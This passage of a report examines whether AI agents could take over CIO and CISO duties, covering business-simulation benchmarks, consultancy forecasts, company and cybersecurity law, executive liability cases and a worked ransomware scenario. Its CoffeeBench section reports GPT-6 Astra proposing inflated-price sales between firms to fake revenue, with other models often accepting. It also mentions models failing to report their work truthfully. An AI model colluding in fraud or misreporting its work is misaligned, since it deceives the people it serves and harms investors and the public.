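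The score counts only cash at the end, which makes some results look better than they were. In its best attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers left by day 420, and Opus 4.8 lost all its customers about halfway through. Of the three models that made money, only Fable 5 still had customers in the last week.

Newer models did better in an easier setting. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) had agents spend 90 simulated days running six companies that grow, roast and sell coffee to one another. The tested model ran one roaster, which began with $7,000 in cash. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned an average of $15,925 and GPT-6 Astra $14,369, compared with $3,163 for a set of fixed rules. Five of the eight models beat the rules.

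Sugiura and colleagues also gave both roasters a revenue target, because targets are a common cause of accounting fraud in human companies. GPT-6 Astra proposed that the roasters sell each other goods at inflated prices so that both could book the revenue. Sonnet 5.5 refused every proposal of this kind, but other models often accepted. An executive agent would also have targets, such as the number of incidents it closes or the money it saves, and a second agent might help it meet them dishonestly.

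Managing money over many years proved harder. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) tested eleven models on allocating a simulated company's resources for 132 months. The company survived to the end in only 16% of runs, and larger models weren't reliably better.

All of this is weak evidence about whether software could do the job of a CIO or CISO. The shops have a handful of employees, no regulator oversees their computers, and a company steps in to fix serious mistakes. The simulations reduce product quality to a number and leave out lawyers, office politics and attackers. None of these experiments tested a human manager in the same position, and many new shops run by people also lose money in their first five months. The failures to apply a policy and to report work truthfully are more relevant, because they appeared in different settings and concern duties that any executive has.

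### Predictions about the three jobs

The Free Press Journal reports that Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs, told Business Insider that AI will eventually run companies completely. He has also said that his shop proves businesses shouldn't give AI full control, according to Entrepreneur. The two statements are consistent if the first is about the future and the second about today. The start-up Skyfall AI plans to go further by buying a company and giving an AI the authority to double its revenue, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026).

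In *AI and the CIO* (2026), the Swiss business school IMD expects operational IT jobs to shrink while jobs in architecture and governance grow, because a company with more software has more to connect and control. Employees without technical training can now build applications and automate their own work, and AI is taking over monitoring, incident response and patching. IMD describes how these changes might shrink the CIO's job and lead a company to question why it has a separate IT function. It wants IT departments to recruit, audit and retire AI agents as carefully as human employees.

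The consultancy BCG predicts that CIOs who try to keep a monopoly on building software will become irrelevant, while those who manage "digital labor" will gain influence. That work would include tracking every AI agent's permissions, owner and performance. In *The AI CIO Will Govern Outcomes At Scale*, Forrester predicts that by 2030 CIOs will be accountable in real time for what autonomous systems do.

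These organisations sell to the people whose future they describe. Forrester ends its article by inviting clients to book a session, and IMD advertises its courses partway through its article. A consultancy that expected the CIO to disappear would have trouble selling advice to CIOs. The forecast may still be right, but it needs better evidence than the forecasters' agreement with one another.

Deloitte (2026) surveyed 662 senior technology leaders at organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. Of these organisations, 95% had a CIO or equivalent and 71% had five or more executives in charge of technology, up from the year before. More than seven in ten respondents felt inspired or determined about the future of their role.

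The survey is weak evidence that the jobs are safe. Deloitte asked technology leaders, so its sample was unlikely to include many companies without one. Their answers about the future are opinions from people who hope to keep their posts. The rise in the number of technology executives is more useful, though it might reflect a change in the mix of companies surveyed. It gives no sign that large companies had begun to abolish the posts by early 2026.

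In their forecasts, BCG and IMD also overlook that software could do much of the governing they describe, such as listing agents, checking their permissions and tracking their costs. If agents became reliable enough to run the network, they could probably keep the inventory of agents too. The executive would then only set limits and answer for the results, which might need fewer people. Small companies, which often have no CIO today, could go on without one and use agents where they now hire an outside provider.

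### Company law

Software can't join a board of directors in Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies. Section 141(b) of the state's General Corporation Law requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human. In the UK, section 155 of the Companies Act 2006 requires only one director to be a natural person, and the others may be companies. Parliament passed a stricter rule in 2015 that would require all directors to be human, with exceptions, but governments left it unused for at least a decade. A British company could in theory serve as a director of another company and let an AI agent decide its votes, but the company serving as director would need a human director of its own.

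Neither Delaware nor UK company law requires a company to have a CIO or a CTO. Section 142 of the Delaware law leaves officers' titles and duties to the company's bylaws or its board, as long as somebody can sign certain documents and record the minutes. A private company in the UK doesn't even need a company secretary. American federal law and EU law also seem to have no general requirement, although the Clinger-Cohen Act of 1996 requires US federal agencies to have CIOs. A private company could therefore abolish both posts, and responsibility for its technology would fall to the chief executive and the board.

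The directors could then let an agent make many of the decisions, but they would have to supervise it. British directors must exercise independent judgement and reasonable care, skill and diligence. A director who approved whatever the agent proposed would struggle to show any of these. In Delaware, shareholders can sue directors who make no good-faith effort to monitor the company's main risks, although such cases are hard to win. In 2023, in a case about McDonald's former head of human resources, a Delaware court ruled that officers have a similar duty within their own area.

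Delaware also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, or from outside experts whom the company chose with care. Section 141(e) describes such an expert as a "person". An AI agent is not an officer, an employee or a person, so directors who relied directly on its report might not be protected. They probably would be if a CISO checked the report and presented it as her own. This is an inference, as no court seems to have decided the point.

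### Cybersecurity law

The EU's NIS2 Directive covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure. Under Article 20, members of their management bodies must take cybersecurity training, and the bodies must approve the organisation's cybersecurity measures and oversee their implementation. The management bodies can be held liable if the organisation breaks the rules. As a last resort, authorities can seek a temporary ban on the chief executive of an "essential" organisation. The details vary by country because national laws put the directive into effect, and several countries missed the October 2024 deadline.

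Banks, insurers and other financial companies come under a more detailed EU regulation, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Article 5 gives the management body "ultimate responsibility" for managing IT risk. That body has to decide how much risk the company will tolerate, set and review the budget for keeping systems running, and approve the policy on outside suppliers. An agent could draft all of these documents, but a bank whose directors never discussed them would be in breach of DORA.

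Neither of these EU laws requires a human to approve each firewall rule or laptop isolation. A board could approve a policy that lets an agent isolate up to five laptops without asking, and could then review the results every month. The board would need to understand the policy well enough to defend it.

New York's financial regulator requires the banks, insurers and other companies it licenses to designate a CISO, under section 500.4 of its cybersecurity regulation. Small companies are exempt. The regulation defines a CISO as a "qualified individual", which rules out software. The CISO must report in writing to the board or its equivalent at least once a year. The CISO and the company's highest-ranking executive must also sign an annual statement about whether the company complied with the regulation.

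The CISO may work for an outside provider, but then the company remains responsible and must name a senior member of its own staff to direct the provider. A company could probably use a similar arrangement with agents. For example, an outside CISO might supervise agents that do most of the work for twenty small insurers, as long as she knew enough about each insurer to sign its statement honestly.

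Companies with shares on American stock markets also have to tell investors about serious attacks. Since December 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required a company to file a report within four business days of deciding that an incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident. The rule doesn't specify who decides, but an authorised officer must sign the report. The company can delay filing if the US Attorney General finds that disclosure would seriously threaten national security or public safety.

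### The EU's AI Act

The laws on cybersecurity regulate organisations, whereas the AI Act also regulates the systems they use. Apart from its bans, the Act's strictest rules apply to AI systems classed as "high-risk". Under Article 14, suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. They should also be aware of automation bias. The article doesn't require a person to approve every action, so a human on the loop can be enough. But in the experiments on supervision, reviewers with all of these powers still missed many errors.

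The high-risk list includes AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, which covers cloud services, data centres, internet exchanges and public telecoms networks. Recital 55 of the Act, one of the introductory passages that guide how courts read it, describes safety components as systems that directly protect physical infrastructure, people or property but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function. One of its examples is a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. An agent that manages routers for a telecoms company may therefore fall outside the list, even though it helps run critical digital infrastructure.

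Recital 55 also excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. An agent that only sorts alerts and isolates infected machines would therefore fall outside this part of the list. An agent that configures routers probably would too, because a network can't function without routing. An agent that also controlled the fire alarms would probably be covered. Recitals aren't binding in themselves, and no court seems to have ruled on such a case, so an operator whose agent does several jobs would need legal advice.

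The Act may treat an agent that manages the engineers more strictly than one that manages the network. The high-risk list includes AI intended for recruiting staff, evaluating their performance, or making decisions about promotion and dismissal. An agent that did Luna's job in Paris would very likely belong in this category. An agent that ranked analysts by how many alerts they closed could also belong there, which an IT department might not expect.

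An amending law has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses on this list, including critical infrastructure and employment. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. Until December 2027, NIS2 and DORA will matter more to a European company that lets agents run its network.

### When security chiefs have been personally liable

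In 2016, hackers copied data on about 57 million of Uber's passengers and drivers. Joe Sullivan, the company's chief security officer, arranged to pay them $100,000 through a programme meant for researchers who report flaws. The hackers signed agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach, and Sullivan kept the new one from the investigators.

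A jury convicted him in October 2022 of obstructing the investigation and concealing a crime. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

The SolarWinds case ended differently. Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in updates to the company's network management software, and thousands of organisations installed them. In October 2023, the SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors about how weak the company's defences were. A judge dismissed most of the claims in July 2024 but let those about a security statement on the company's website continue. The SEC dropped the remaining claims in November 2025, so neither Brown nor SolarWinds was found liable.

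In both cases, the security chief faced charges over what he told outsiders or kept from them, not simply because an attacker got in. A CISO who lets an agent contain attacks therefore faces less personal legal risk from the agent's mistakes than from a false report about them. She would be taking a serious risk if she signed an agent's draft saying that no customer data had left the network, knowing that nobody had checked. If she had checked with reasonable care and the draft was still wrong, fraud or concealment would be hard to prove, because these offences depend on what she knew or intended.

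Some regulators can fine executives without proving dishonesty. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises UK banks, fined TSB's former CIO, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 in 2023. It found that he had failed to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank properly supervised its main IT supplier. An executive who trusted an AI supplier's assurances without testing them could face a similar complaint, so the TSB case may be a better guide than Uber or SolarWinds to the risks of delegating to AI agents.

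### A ransomware attack, decision by decision

Suppose ransomware strikes a New York insurance company at 2 a.m. on a Tuesday. The company is listed on an American exchange and has a subsidiary in Ireland. Within a minute, an AI agent isolates five laptops, the most it may isolate without approval. It then wakes the CISO with a timeline, a list of 60 other machines that show signs of infection, and a recommendation to disconnect them all.

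The CISO approves, and by 3 a.m. she has confirmed a ransomware attack. The agent recommends shutting down the system that pays claims. Containment is urgent, but policyholders are waiting for money, so the company's rules leave this decision to the chief executive or her deputy. The agent can estimate how many payments a shutdown would delay and how far the ransomware might spread without one.

| Decision | What the agent can draft or do | Who decides or signs | Legal deadline |
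| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isolate the first laptops | Do it, within its limit | The CISO, in advance, by setting the limit | None |
| Shut down claims payments | Compare the harm of each option | Chief executive or deputy | None |
| Notify the Irish regulator | Fill in the form from the logs | A named manager at the subsidiary | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and within 24 hours of discovery |
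| Notify New York's regulator | Fill in the form | CISO | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred |
| Decide whether the attack is material | Estimate the cost and the number of customers affected | Senior executives, with lawyers | Without unreasonable delay |
| Report to investors | Write the first version | An authorised officer signs | 4 business days after the decision on materiality |
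| Pay the ransom | Compare the costs and check sanctions lists | Chief executive and board | In New York, notice within 24 hours of paying |

The law doesn't require all of the names in the third column. DORA and the New York regulation put the duty to notify on the company, so in principle an agent could send the forms by itself. A company would still be wise to have a person read them first, because a false statement to a regulator is hard to take back. An agent would be very useful for tracking the deadlines. If the Irish subsidiary classified the attack as major at 10 a.m. in Dublin, its first report would be due by 2 p.m. The notice to New York's regulator would be due by 3 a.m. on Friday.

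The deadline for telling investors about an attack depends on when executives decide that it is material. If they decided on Thursday, the company would have to file its report by the following Wednesday. An agent can count the affected customers, but whether a reasonable investor would care may depend on a merger that only four people know about. Executives might also be tempted to delay the report by putting off the decision, so the agent's timeline should record when they received each piece of evidence.

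The ransom shows how far a calculation can go. Suppose the criminals want $1.5 million and each day without the system costs $400,000. Restoring from backups would take 10 days. If the company pays, it needs 4 days to try the criminals' decryption program, which works with probability $p$. If the program fails, the company has to restore from backups after all. In millions of dollars, the expected costs are

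$$\text{pay: } 1.5 + 0.4\,\bigl(4 + 10(1-p)\bigr) = 7.1 - 4p \qquad\qquad \text{refuse: } 0.4 \times 10 = 4$$

Paying is cheaper on average only if $p$ is above about 78%. An agent could produce this within seconds, but nobody knows whether this group's program works 70% or 85% of the time, and the answer changes the recommendation. (These figures are also invented.)

The formula also leaves out the factors that may matter most. The criminals may have copied customers' medical records and could publish them even if the company pays, and the payment would fund their next attack. If the group is under American sanctions, the Treasury can penalise the company for paying even if it didn't know who was behind the attack. Within 30 days, New York's regulator would want a written explanation of why payment was necessary and which alternatives the company considered. The chief executive can use the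 agent's comparison in that explanation, but she will have to say why she accepted it.
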